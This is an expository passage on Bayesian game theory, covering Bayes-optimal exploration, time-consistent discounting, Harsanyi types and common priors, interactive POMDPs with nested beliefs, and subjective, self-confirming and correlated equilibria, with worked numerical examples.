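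Reinforcement-learning researchers usually describe this problem as a trade-off between *exploration* (trying actions to learn about them) and *exploitation* (taking the actions that look best so far). Many learning methods handle it with an added rule, such as trying a random action now and then. *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* estimates how much the player could gain from learning an action's true value and adds this to the action's expected value. A Bayes-optimal player needs no such bonus, because the recursion already counts the later rewards that better information would bring. In their survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) count this among the main advantages of the Bayesian approach. Leike likewise warns against thinking of Bayes-optimal players as pure exploiters, since they explore when their beliefs make it worthwhile.

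How much a Bayes-optimal player explores depends on the game. In matching pennies with a known reward table, showing heads and showing tails reveal the opponent's action equally well. So if the opponent ignores the player's actions, the player has no reason to experiment and plays to win the current round.

### Why the plan stays optimal

Before the first week, Builder 1 plans to drop to 80 if he loses with 85. If he does lose, dropping to 80 is still his best option. In general, a Bayes-optimal player who reaches a history that he thought possible has no reason to change the plan he made for it at the start.

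This is partly due to Bayes' rule. When the player reaches a history, his posterior is the one he already used when planning for that history. His preferences between future rewards must also stay the same. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove in *Time Consistent Discounting* that a player's plans are consistent in all environments exactly when the weights he uses later are a constant multiple of his original weights for the remaining rounds. The discount γ(t) meets this condition because each round's weight does not change as the round approaches, and dividing by Γ(t) multiplies all the remaining weights by the same number.

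A player who weights rewards by how far in the future they are is consistent only if he discounts geometrically. Lattimore and Hutter show what can go wrong otherwise, using a player who can collect a single reward that grows the longer he waits. The reward is 2/3 in the second round, 3/4 in the third, and approaches 1. If he cares equally about the current round and the next and not at all about later ones, he always prefers to wait one more round, so he never collects anything. A geometric discounter with γ = 0.9 plans to collect 3/4 in the third round and does so.

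The argument is about exactly optimal strategies. Leike notes that a strategy within ε of the optimum at the start may later fall short by more than ε. For example, a mistake that lowers the value by 0.5 after a history with probability 0.01 lowers the initial value by at most 0.005, but a player who reaches that history loses the full 0.5.

### A prisoner's dilemma with an unknown opponent

Suppose player 1 knows he is playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.9. He thinks player 2 follows grim trigger with probability q and otherwise always defects. The two kinds of opponent make different first moves, so player 1 will know after one round which kind he faces.

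If player 1 cooperates in the first round and player 2 does too, player 2 follows grim trigger, and player 1 does best to cooperate forever. If player 2 defects instead, player 1 should defect from then on. If player 1 defects in the first round, both kinds of opponent will defect in all later rounds, so he should too. The table gives the total discounted reward of each plan, with the first round counted at full weight. Dividing these totals by 10 gives the values.

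| first move | against grim trigger | against always defect | expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | 30 | 9 | 9 + 21q |
| defect | 13 | 10 | 10 + 3q |

Against grim trigger, the two values are 3 and 1.3, as before. Against an opponent who always defects, cooperating first earns 0 and then 1 in every later round, for a total of 9. Cooperating is optimal when 9 + 21q is at least 10 + 3q, or when q is at least 1/18.

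Player 1 should therefore cooperate even if he is more than 90 per cent sure that player 2 always defects. In the first round, cooperating earns him 1 less than defecting, whichever opponent he faces. But with probability q, it earns him 3 instead of 1 in every later round, a gain worth 18. With a general discount γ, the threshold for q is (1 − γ)/(2γ). It rises to 1/2 for γ = 0.5 and to 1 for γ = 1/3, so a player that impatient would defect unless he were certain of facing grim trigger, in which case he would be indifferent.

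The threshold is low because player 1 can respond to what he sees. If he had to choose in advance between always cooperating and always defecting, cooperation would be worth 30q and defection 10 + 3q, so he would cooperate only if q were at least 10/27, or about 0.37. Playing the best response to the more likely opponent can also be suboptimal. At q = 0.1, that would mean defecting, which is worth 10.3, whereas cooperating first is worth 11.1.

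A player who knew the opponent's strategy would do better still, earning 30 against grim trigger and 10 against an opponent who always defects, an average of 10 + 20q. At q = 0.1 this is 12, so learning the strategy before the first round would raise player 1's expected payoff by 0.9. Leike proves more generally that the optimal value in a mixture of environments is never higher than the weighted average of the optimal values in each of them, and the difference is what the player loses by having to learn which environment he is in.

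Both possible opponents in this example follow fixed rules. If player 2 also chose his moves based on beliefs about player 1, player 1's prior would have to cover strategies that result from such beliefs.

### What optimality relative to a prior does not guarantee

A Bayes-optimal strategy is best on average over the environments in the prior, weighted by their prior probabilities, but its value in the actual environment σ_i may be much lower than the best attainable. Suppose player 1 gives grim trigger a probability of 0.01 and player 2 follows it. Player 1 defects in the first round and learns player 2's strategy when player 2 cooperates in that round, but player 2 will never cooperate again. Player 1's total payoff is 13, although he made no error in reasoning. A player who knew player 2's strategy from the start would have earned 30.

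Leike compares several standards for judging a strategy and rejects Bayes-optimality as an objective one because it depends on the choice of prior. Some priors even make it optimal never to try the actions that would correct them. However, if the actual environment has positive prior probability, a player's estimate of the value of the strategy he is following converges to its true value. His estimates for other strategies need not converge, so he may never discover that one of them is better.

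This can happen with ordinary beliefs. Suppose builder 1 knows that the client hires the lowest bidder, discounts with γ = 0.9, and believes that his cheaper rival bids the same amount every week, 83 with 95 per cent probability and 88 with 5 per cent. Bidding 80 forever is worth 50 in total discounted profit. Trying 85 once, and keeping to it only if it wins, is worth 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 45 = 47.75. He therefore bids 80, wins, and learns nothing about his rival, since 80 beats both 83 and 88. The next week he faces the same choice with the same beliefs. If the rival's bid is 88, he keeps earning 5 a week, as he predicted, when he could earn 10.

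## How do beliefs cover opponents who hold beliefs themselves?

An opponent who updates his beliefs and maximises expected reward still follows a strategy, so the believed environment ξ_i can cover him too. But choosing the prior is difficult, because his strategy depends on what he believes about the player trying to predict him.

Suppose two builders share a muddy access road, and each decides independently whether to repair it. A passable road is worth 1 to each builder, whoever does the work. Repairing it costs a builder either 0.3 or 0.8, and only he knows which. Builder 1 would like to leave the job to builder 2, so he needs to estimate how likely builder 2 is to do it. That depends on builder 2's cost and on how likely builder 2 thinks builder 1 is to do it, which in turn depends on what builder 2 believes about builder 1's cost.

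Suppose two players do not know each other's payoffs. Player 1's first-order expectation is a probability distribution over player 2's possible payoffs. His second-order expectation is a distribution over the first-order expectations that player 2 might hold, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, called this an infinite regress and thought it was the main reason game theorists had made so little progress with such games. The number of expectations also grows with the number of players. A player with two opponents needs two first-order expectations and four second-order ones.

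MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Games*, a set of lecture notes, builds the levels one by one. X_0 is the set of possible facts, and each later set is

X_k = X_(k−1) × Δ(X_(k−1))

At each level, a belief is a joint distribution over the facts and the other player's beliefs at all lower levels. In the road example, a first-order belief is a single number, the probability that the other builder's cost is 0.3. A second-order belief is a distribution over such numbers, and a third-order belief is a distribution over those distributions.

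### Types

Harsanyi's solution gives each player a *type*, which fixes his payoffs and his probabilities for the other players' types. In the road example, each builder has two types, cheap (cost 0.3) and dear (cost 0.8). Suppose both builders know the following table of probabilities.

| | builder 2 cheap | builder 2 dear |
|---|---|---|
| **builder 1 cheap** | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **builder 1 dear** | 0.2 | 0.3 |

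Each builder learns his own type and applies Bayes' rule. If builder 1 is cheap, he thinks builder 2 is cheap with probability 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. If builder 1 is dear, that probability is 0.4. Builder 2 reasons in the same way.

The table determines the whole hierarchy of beliefs. A cheap builder 1 believes with probability 0.6 that builder 2 is cheap and therefore assigns probability 0.6 to builder 1 being cheap. He believes with probability 0.4 that builder 2 is dear and therefore assigns probability 0.4 to builder 1 being cheap. Repeating this step gives his third-order belief and every later one, but neither builder has to work these out to choose an action. The universal type space that Mertens and Zamir constructed in 1985 represents all coherent hierarchies at once.

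A strategy now says what each type does. A *Bayesian equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which every type of every player maximises his expected reward, given his own beliefs about the others' types and given the others' strategies. In the road example, one such equilibrium is for cheap builders to repair the road and dear builders to leave it:

| builder's type | chance that the other repairs | reward for repairing | reward for leaving it |
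|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 0.6 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 0.6 |
| dear | 0.4 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 0.4 |

Harsanyi uses types to turn uncertainty about the rules into uncertainty about a chance event. He imagines a lottery at the start that draws every player's type, and each player sees only his own. The players know the rules of this larger game, including the lottery's probabilities, but not everything that has happened in it. In terms of σ, the lottery is an opening round in which each player observes his type.

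### The common prior and its critics

The table of probabilities is a *common prior*, a single distribution from which all the players' beliefs follow once each has learned his own type. Harsanyi called such beliefs consistent. A common prior implies that players disagree only because they have different information. Harsanyi interpreted it as the view of an outside observer who has all the information the players share but none of their private information.

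He also admitted that the lottery was unrealistic because it seems to imply that a player exists for a moment before he learns his own type. A builder always knew his own cost, so it is unclear whose belief the table describes. Kojevnikov and Song (2026), in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games Without Common Priors*, cite Dekel and Gul among the critics who consider the common prior neither plausible nor meaningful as an account of what players know and believe. The paper adds that economists keep using the common prior largely because it makes games easier to analyse and guarantees that equilibria exist.

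Beliefs without a common prior are easy to construct. Suppose builder 1 still thinks the two costs tend to go together, as in the table, but builder 2 thinks they are unrelated and gives builder 1 an even chance of being cheap whatever builder 2's own cost is. No single table can produce both sets of beliefs. Under builder 1's beliefs, the product of the two diagonal entries must be (0.6 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.4) = 2.25 times the product of the other two, while builder 2's beliefs require the two products to be equal.

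The equilibrium still holds. A low-cost builder 2 now expects 0.7 from repairing the road and 0.5 from leaving it alone, while a high-cost one expects 0.2 from repairing it and 0.5 from leaving it alone. Each type's choice is still best given his own beliefs, which is all that a Bayesian equilibrium requires.

Harsanyi credits Reinhard Selten with a version of the model that covers such cases. Selten treats each type as a separate player, so the road example becomes a four-player game. An equilibrium of that game is a Bayesian equilibrium of the original. If there are finitely many types and actions, Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, whether or not the players' beliefs are consistent.

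The case of infinitely many types is harder. Kojevnikov and Song prove existence under a condition they call absolute continuity of beliefs. It requires a single reference distribution over types, under which the players' types are independent. Any event with probability zero under this distribution must also have probability zero in the beliefs of every type of every player. Nobody has to believe the reference distribution itself. In Kalai and Lehrer's work, absolute continuity instead relates a player's beliefs to actual play.

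The proof by Kojevnikov and Song replaces the original game with one in which each player chooses a whole strategy and receives the average of his types' expected rewards, weighted by the reference distribution. Standard theorems provide a Nash equilibrium of this averaged game. In that equilibrium, any types that still act badly have total probability zero, since otherwise the player could raise his average by correcting them. Kojevnikov and Song then assign these types their best actions. This does not affect the other players because, under the condition, every other player also gives those types probability zero.

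The condition always holds when there are countably many types, and an equilibrium then exists if, for example, each player has finitely many actions and rewards are bounded. The condition fails when two players observe the same signal, which can take any value between 0 and 1. Each player is then certain of the other's signal, and no distribution can give positive probability to every possible value.

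A game that fails the condition may have no equilibrium. Kojevnikov and Song discuss Friedenberg and Meier's (2017) version of an example from Hellman (2014), in which two players have two actions each. Every type is certain of the payoff table and the opponent's type, and no two types of the same player are certain of the same combination. Hellman proved that this game has no Bayesian equilibrium in measurable strategies, meaning strategies regular enough for expected rewards to be defined.

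### Models of other players' models

A second approach is to work out what a single player should do. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) sets out the *interactive POMDP*, which dates from 2005. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a single-player problem in which the player acts on probabilities for a hidden state of the world. In an interactive POMDP, the hidden state also includes a model of each other player.

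A model may be a simple mechanical rule, such as choosing every action with equal probability. It may also describe the other player as a Bayes-optimal player with particular payoffs and beliefs, and is then much the same as one of Harsanyi's types. Because these beliefs can be about the first player's own models, the regress returns. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cut it off at a finite level:

- A level-0 player has beliefs about the world only and treats other players' actions as noise.
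- A level-1 player has beliefs about the world and about the others' level-0 models.
- A level-2 player has beliefs about the world and about the others' models up to level 1, and so on.

Suppose player 1 has the belief b(s, m), where s is a state of the world and m is a model of player 2. He takes action a_1 and observes o_1. His new belief in the state s′ and the model m′ is proportional to

Σ b(s, m) × P(a_2 | m) × T(s′ | s, a_1, a_2) × O_1(o_1 | s′, a_1, a_2) × O_2(o_2 | s′, a_1, a_2)

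The sum runs over every old state s and every combination of old model m, action a_2 and observation o_2 that would turn m into m′. P(a_2 | m) is the probability that player 2 takes action a_2 under model m. To find it, player 1 has to solve player 2's decision problem as the model describes it, and if several actions tie for best, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi give each the same probability. T is the probability that the world moves to s′, and O_1 and O_2 are the probabilities of the two players' observations. Player 1 never sees o_2, so he considers every observation player 2 might have made and works out how each would have changed player 2's beliefs.

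### The tiger game

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the update with a game in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. In each round, each player can open a door or listen. The payoff is 10 for finding the prize, −100 for meeting the tiger, and −1 for listening. A listener hears a growl from the correct side with probability 0.85. He may also hear a creak, which suggests that the other player has opened a door. If both players listen, he hears no creak with probability 0.9. Whenever anyone opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side.

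Suppose player 1 has no idea where the tiger is and knows that player 2 has none either. Player 1 listens, and hears a growl from the left and no creak. He first works out that player 2, being undecided, must have listened too. Player 2 therefore now believes that the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85 or 0.15, depending on which growl he heard. This leaves four combinations:

| tiger | player 2's belief in "left" | probability before player 1's own observation | probability afterwards |
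|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.85 | 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| left | 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| right | 0.85 | 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| right | 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 | 0.1275 |

To get the last column, player 1 multiplies the first two rows by 0.85 and the others by 0.15, then divides by the total of 0.5. The silence changes nothing, since it was equally likely in all four cases. He now assigns probability 0.85 to the tiger being on the left, and probability 0.7225 + 0.0225 = 0.745 to player 2 also leaning left.

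Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi then compared a level-1 player with one who treats the other player as constant noise and assumes that the other player opens each door with probability 0.1 and listens with probability 0.8. They derived these probabilities from a player 2 who has one round left and is equally likely to hold any belief about the tiger. In the last round, opening a door is worthwhile only if a player is at least 90 per cent sure which side is safe.

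In a three-round game, the level-1 player starts with no information about player 2's beliefs. After a growl from the left and no creak, he predicts that player 2 will listen with probability 0.966, open the right door with probability 0.025 and open the left door with probability 0.009. His expected reward is higher than that of the player who assumes noise.

Tracking beliefs accounts for only part of this gain. In a one-round game, the two players expect the same reward. In a two-round game, the level-1 player expects more, but only because he anticipates that player 2 will plan differently with one round left. Tracking player 2's beliefs starts to help in three-round games. Each expected reward assumes that the player's own model is correct, so the comparison does not show how either player would do against a different kind of opponent.

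### The cost of nesting

To predict a level-1 opponent, a level-2 player has to solve that opponent's problem, which requires solving the problems of the level-0 players the opponent considers possible. If there are at most M models at each level, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi calculate that a level-l player has to solve on the order of M^l single-player problems. With 100 models per level, that is 10,000 problems at level 2 and a million at level 3. Each problem can be hard to solve, and if the game has no last round, no algorithm can solve every such problem exactly.

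In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014) reduced the computation by replacing exact beliefs with random samples. Each sample contains a state of the world and a model of the other player, whose own beliefs are also a set of samples. For the tiger game, they compared the time taken by one belief update with 500 samples to that of a method that evaluates beliefs on a regular grid of 500 points.

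| level | grid | samples | speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.65 seconds | 0.148 seconds | 146 times |
| 2 | 34 minutes 40 seconds | 2 minutes 23 seconds | 15 times |

Sampling is faster at both levels, but it is almost a thousand times slower at level 2 than at level 1. Even with the same number of samples at every level, the total grows exponentially with depth. In a larger problem, in which a drone searches nine sectors for a moving target, an update at level 2 took nearly three minutes with only 100 samples, and Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz could not run the grid method at that level.

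The number of possible futures also grows with the length of the game, and *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) notes that sampling beliefs does not reduce this growth. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz therefore also sample the observations that a player is likely to make, which reduces the problem considerably but does not remove it. An alternative method plans only for selected beliefs. According to *Interactive POMDP Lite*, however, the size of those beliefs grows exponentially as the other player plans further ahead.

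Later work reduces computation in other ways. Schwartz's *Towards Scalable and Robust Decision Making in Partially Observable, Multi-Agent Systems* adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which explores randomly sampled futures, to nested beliefs. *Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning* works with a given set of possible behaviours for the other players, so the planner doesn't need to model the beliefs behind them. *MuMA-ToM* (2024) models how two people reason about each other's goals, but only to level 1. *NestRL* (2026) trains policies for each level against a fixed set of policies from the level below. These policies learn a compact summary of the interaction so far, which replaces the exact nested update. These methods reduce the computation that nesting requires, but a player at any finite level still relies on assumptions about the bottom level.

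### Why more levels may not help

In a variant of matching pennies, the players each choose α or β. The *matcher* earns 2 if both choose α, 1 if both choose β, and nothing otherwise. The *mismatcher* earns 1 if the choices differ and nothing if they match. A level-0 mismatcher chooses α or β with equal probability, and each later player responds optimally to the one before.

| level | player | expects the other to choose | reward for α | reward for β | chooses |
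|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | mismatcher | – | – | – | α or β at random |
| 1 | matcher | α or β at random | 1 | 0.5 | α |
| 2 | mismatcher | α | 0 | 1 | β |
| 3 | matcher | β | 0 | 1 | β |
| 4 | mismatcher | β | 1 | 0 | α |
| 5 | matcher | α | 2 | 0 | α |

The level-5 matcher makes the same choice as the level-1 matcher, so from there on the choices repeat every four levels and never converge.

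In the only equilibrium, both players randomise, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between α and β. Let q be the probability that the mismatcher chooses α. The matcher then expects 2q from α and 1 − q from β, and he is willing to randomise only if these are equal, so q = 1/3. If the matcher chooses α with probability p, the mismatcher expects 1 − p from α and p from β, so p = 1/2.

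Reasoning more deeply than the opponent doesn't guarantee a better result. A level-3 matcher beats a level-2 mismatcher because he predicts the mismatcher's choice correctly. A level-5 matcher loses to the same opponent because he expects a level-4 mismatcher and chooses α, while the level-2 mismatcher chooses β. In this game, being three levels ahead is as bad for the matcher as being one level behind.

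Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi allow a player to spread his beliefs over all the lower levels, which makes him less likely to be completely wrong. For instance, a matcher who gives probability 2/3 to a level-2 mismatcher and 1/3 to a level-4 mismatcher expects α with probability 1/3, as in equilibrium. But the nesting doesn't lead him to these weights. No single model of a Bayes-optimal mismatcher gives 1/3 either, because such a mismatcher chooses α with probability 0 or 1 if he has a preference, and with probability 1/2 if he is indifferent, under the equal-probability rule for ties.

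Kets (2014), in *Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information*, notes that the standard framework models players as reasoning to infinite depth, and generalises Harsanyi's types to cover players who reason only to a finite depth. If every player reasons to infinite depth, there is no lowest level from which to start the calculation, so the players' beliefs and strategies must form a fixed point in which each is consistent with the others. Reflective oracles later provided such fixed points for a very broad class of games.

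### What a purely subjective player can do without

The Bayes-optimal player of the previous section needs only a prior over environments. He doesn't have to explain why his opponents behave as they do or share his prior with anyone. A matcher may believe that the mismatcher chooses α with probability 1/3, perhaps from watching him play against others.

Bayesian equilibrium requires much more, even without a common prior. The players must agree on the list of types and on what each type believes, and they must correctly predict what each type will do. In the road example, knowing the table of types is not enough to make that prediction, because the game has other equilibria. In one, builder 1 repairs the road whatever his cost and builder 2 never does. In another, the roles are reversed. A builder who knows the table, but not which equilibrium the other expects, is still uncertain about the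 other's strategy. A subjective player can express that uncertainty by assigning a probability to each strategy.

In an interactive POMDP, a player works out his own best plan without assuming an equilibrium. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi list this among the framework's advantages, and they leave open whether players who reason this way would reach an equilibrium. But their finite version requires each player to assume that everyone else reasons less deeply than he does. If two players both assume this about each other, at least one is wrong. A purely subjective player can give some probability to an opponent who reasons more deeply than he does, as long as his prior includes that opponent's strategy.

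This freedom also allows players to hold beliefs that are inconsistent with each other. In the road example, a builder who is more than 70 per cent sure that the other will repair the road does best to leave it alone, whatever his own cost. If both builders are that confident, neither repairs the road and both earn nothing, even though each has chosen optimally given his beliefs.

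## When do players whose beliefs are never contradicted play an equilibrium?

Two builders who each leave the road to the other find out the next morning that they were wrong. The builder who bids 80 every week does so because he thinks his rival bids 83, when the rival actually bids 88. He expects to win and earn 5, and every week he does, so he never sees evidence that his belief is wrong.

Kalai and Lehrer (1991), in *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games*, study play in which only mistakes like the bidder's remain. In a *subjective equilibrium*, each player's strategy is optimal given his own beliefs, and those beliefs give the correct probability to everything he may observe in actual play. They use another name for the same idea in *Private-Beliefs Equilibrium* (1991). Players who start out uncertain can reach a subjective equilibrium by learning if their priors meet certain conditions.

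The requirement on beliefs is easy to write in the notation used for σ_i. Let W_ξ(h_i) be the probability that the believed environment ξ_i produces the percepts in h_i if player i takes the actions in h_i. Then, for every private history h_i,

S_i(h_i) × W_ξ(h_i) = S_i(h_i) × W_i(h_i)

The left side is the probability that player i expects, and the right side is the true probability. If his own strategy never leads to h_i, then S_i(h_i) is zero and the equation holds whatever he believes. So ξ_i has to agree with σ_i only where the player's own strategy can lead.

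The condition is stricter than never seeing anything one thought impossible. A player who thinks a coin is fair when it lands heads 52 per cent of the time meets that weaker standard, but his probabilities are wrong, and he could discover this from a long enough record of tosses. In a subjective equilibrium, a player could not discover such an error from any record, and Kalai and Lehrer note that updating can then only reinforce the beliefs.

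A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which each player's beliefs are also correct about actions he never takes. When a subjective equilibrium is not a Nash equilibrium, some player could earn more with another strategy and must be underestimating its value. He correctly estimates the value of his own strategy, because that value depends only on the probabilities of his private histories, and he has those right. If he did not underestimate the better strategy, he would have chosen it. If he overestimates an action enough to affect his choice, he tries it and learns the truth.

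### Staying out

Suppose a player decides every round whether to enter a market or stay out. Staying out earns him 0.5. Entering earns him 1 if the second player is kind and 0 if the second player is hostile. He sees what the second player did only if he enters. The second player earns 1 each round for being kind and 0 for being hostile, whatever the first player does, so the second player is always kind. The first player doesn't know the second player's rewards. He believes the second player is kind with probability 0.3 and that whichever type the second player is, kind or hostile, never changes.

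If he enters once, he learns the truth. With probability 0.3 he goes on entering and earns 1 in every round. With probability 0.7 he earns 0 in this round and goes back to 0.5 afterwards. With geometric discounting, the value of trying is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × γ × 0.5 = 0.3 + 0.35γ

Staying out forever has value 0.5, so he tries only if γ is above 0.2/0.35 = 4/7 ≈ 0.57. Waiting does not help, because he learns nothing while he waits. With γ = 0.5, trying is worth 0.475, so he stays out forever. He expects 0.5 in every round and gets it, although entering every round would earn him 1.

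Both players' strategies are optimal given their beliefs, and neither ever sees anything he didn't expect, so this is a subjective equilibrium. No Nash equilibrium has the same play, because the other player is kind in every Nash equilibrium and the best response to that is to enter.

A more patient player needs less optimism to try. If he believes the other player is kind with probability p, he tries when p is above (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), which is 1/3 for γ = 0.5 and 1/11 for γ = 0.9. But for any γ below 1, some positive p is low enough to keep him out. His choice also depends on his belief that the trait is permanent. If he thought that the other player chose afresh every round and was kind with probability 0.3, he would learn nothing about the next round from one try, and he would stay out however patient he was.

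### Self-confirming equilibrium

Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, arrived at nearly the same concept from a different starting point. They consider a game played many times, in which players see the moves their opponents make but not the moves those opponents would have made in positions that never arose. They call a set of strategies a *self-confirming equilibrium* if every player responds optimally to what he expects of the others and his expectations are right for every position that play reaches. Levine and Fudenberg see equilibrium as the outcome of learning, and they compare a player with false beliefs to a gambler who has stopped testing a slot machine.

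Levine and Fudenberg state the condition for a single game that players play repeatedly, whereas Kalai and Lehrer state it for one infinitely long game. The definitions can also differ in what players observe. Battigalli and Bordoli (2022), in *Strong Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium*, define self-confirming equilibrium for players who may get only imperfect feedback about each other's moves. Each player then has to predict only his own observations correctly, as in subjective equilibrium. Levine and Fudenberg coined the term "self-confirming equilibrium", but Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, trace the concept to Battigalli's 1987 work.

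Neither definition requires a player to consider whether his beliefs about others are sensible. A player who knew that the other gets a higher payoff from kindness than from hostility would enter the market at once. Battigalli and Bordoli therefore study strategically sophisticated players and relate the outcomes of these players' learning to rationalizability, which roughly means that players expect one another to act reasonably.

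### Why perfect monitoring leads to Nash play

If the player in the market example could see the other's action even while staying out, he would see the other act kindly in the first round and enter in the second. Perfect monitoring rules out false beliefs about what the others are actually doing, but a player can still be wrong about how they would respond to something he never does.

For example, suppose two players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma always cooperate, and each wrongly believes that the other follows grim trigger. With γ = 0.9, each expects 3 from cooperating and 1.3 from defecting, so both cooperate, and neither sees anything that contradicts this belief. Their strategies are not a Nash equilibrium, because either could defect forever and earn 4. Two players who really did follow grim trigger would also cooperate in every round, but they would be in a Nash equilibrium.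 The two pairs differ only in how they would respond to a defection, which never happens.

Kalai and Lehrer prove that whenever monitoring is perfect and players know their own payoffs, the play of a subjective equilibrium is also the play of some Nash equilibrium. In the two-player case, suppose the players follow strategies π_1 and π_2, while player 1 believes that player 2 follows ρ_2, and player 2 believes that player 1 follows ρ_1. If a belief is a mixture of several strategies, Kuhn's theorem converts it into a single equivalent strategy. The pair (ρ_1, ρ_2), in which each player does what the other expects, is the Nash equilibrium.

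1. After any history that can occur in actual play, ρ_2 and π_2 give the same probabilities to player 2's next action. Player 1 sees all of player 2's actions and predicts them correctly, so any difference would show up in his predictions. The same goes for ρ_1 and π_1.
2. The pair (ρ_1, ρ_2) therefore produces exactly the same play as (π_1, π_2), and so does the pair (π_1, ρ_2).
3. Player 1 chose π_1 because it was a best response to ρ_2. Against ρ_2, the strategy ρ_1 leads to the same play as π_1 and so earns the same. Hence ρ_1 is also a best response to ρ_2. By the same reasoning, ρ_2 is a best response to ρ_1.

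With three or more players, this has to change, because players 1 and 2 may expect different things of player 3, who can follow only one strategy. We therefore make his response depend on who deviated. As long as play stays on the path, everyone follows his actual strategy. If one player alone takes an action that had probability zero, all the others switch to what that player expected them to do. If two players leave the path in the same round, the others can do anything, because no player can cause this by changing only his own strategy. Whatever strategy a player now considers, the others respond as he believed they would. His old strategy was optimal against those responses, so he cannot gain by deviating.

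The switch works only if each player's beliefs about different opponents are independent, as Kalai and Lehrer assume. If builder 1 expects his two rivals to react to a deviation by both bidding 83 or both bidding 88, the rivals would need a shared coin toss to act as he expects. The proof also assumes that player 1 learns nothing about player 2's simultaneous choice from his own. A later variant, subjective embedded equilibrium, drops this assumption.

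According to Kalai and Lehrer, play is still approximately that of a Nash equilibrium when beliefs about actual play are only approximately correct. This is harder to prove, because a player who takes some action once in a thousand rounds can be badly wrong about what follows it while his overall predictions remain nearly perfect.

The theorem is about play and doesn't change the players' actual strategies. In the example, both players still cooperate for a bad reason, and either would gain by experimenting once. The Nash equilibrium may also depend on threats that nobody would want to carry out. If player 1 deviates, player 2 must respond as player 1 expected, even if this hurts player 2. Nash equilibrium permits this because the deviation never happens.

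### Where private observations break the argument

The first step of the proof fails if player 1 does not see player 2's actions. The player who stays out predicts his own percepts perfectly but is wrong about what the other player is doing at that moment. The same is true of the bidder, who wins each week whether his rival bids 83 or 88. To make the bidder's beliefs true, the rival would have to bid 83 even before any deviation. That would change the actual play, and 83 may not be a good bid for the rival.

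When observations are private, the other players may also fail to notice a deviation. If builder 1 bids 85 instead of 80, a rival who bid 88 loses either way. His private history is the same in both cases, so he cannot respond to the deviation, whatever his strategy.

Players whose beliefs are never contradicted can fail to play an equilibrium even when everyone would notice a deviation, if they couldn't tell who was responsible. Suppose two employees share an office, which is worth 1 to each. If either complains anonymously, the manager gives the whole office, worth 3, to one of them and moves the other into the corridor, which is worth 0. The manager doesn't care which of them gets the office. Each employee believes that the manager would favour the other, so neither complains, and they never learn what the manager would have done.

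At least one of them is wrong, and here no change to the manager's strategy can make it an equilibrium for both employees to keep quiet. Let r be the probability that the manager favours employee 2. Employee 1 keeps quiet only if 3(1 − r) is at most 1, so r must be at least 2/3. Employee 2 keeps quiet only if 3r is at most 1, so r must be at most 1/3. No r satisfies both conditions, so there is no Nash equilibrium in which both keep quiet for certain. If complaints were signed, the manager could favour employee 2 after a complaint by employee 1, and employee 1 after a complaint by employee 2, and both would be right to keep quiet.

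Levine and Fudenberg claimed in their fourth theorem that a property called consistency, together with other conditions on beliefs, is enough for self-confirming equilibria to have the same outcomes as Nash equilibria. Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, disproved the theorem with a counterexample and proved an alternative that uses a stricter property, strong consistency. In games with observed deviators, where players can tell who left the path, every self-confirming equilibrium is strongly consistent. The correction therefore matters for games like the one with anonymous complaints, but not for games with perfect monitoring.

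### Private histories as types

After a few rounds with private observations, players know different things, and what they know may be correlated. In the auction with three builders, each builder learns only whether he won. Suppose each bids high in the week after a win and low in the week after a loss. Exactly one builder won last week, so exactly one bids high this week. A client who saw only the bids might suspect a secret agreement, although each builder acts only on his private history.

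A private history here corresponds to a type in Harsanyi's model. A builder who lost last week knows that one of his two rivals will bid high, and if the three are otherwise alike, he gives each rival probability 1/2 of being the high bidder. He gets these probabilities by applying Bayes' rule to the distribution P(h) over joint histories, just as a player in Harsanyi's model applies it to the common prior. Harsanyi had to imagine a lottery that draws the types, but in a repeated game the private histories come from earlier rounds that were actually played. The players don't need to know P(h) to be in a subjective equilibrium, because each only has to predict his own percepts correctly.

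Correlated information can support play that independent choices cannot produce. Suppose both builders on the muddy road have a repair cost of 0.3, and each builder sees every evening whether there is water at his own gate. There is water at builder 1's gate only, at builder 2's gate only, or at both, with probability 1/3 each. The water does not affect the costs or the road. Each builder repairs the road the next day if his gate is wet and otherwise leaves it alone.

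| own gate | chance that the other repairs | reward for repairing | reward for leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| wet | 1/2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| dry | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |

Both builders do best to follow the rule. The road always gets repaired, and neither builder does all the work. If they tossed separate coins, they could be sure of a repair only if one of them repaired every time. Game theorists call an arrangement like the builders' rule a *correlated equilibrium*. A device draws a signal for each player from a joint distribution, each player sees only his own signal, and each does best to act on it as the arrangement prescribes. A correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game that includes the device. In this format, the device is part of σ.

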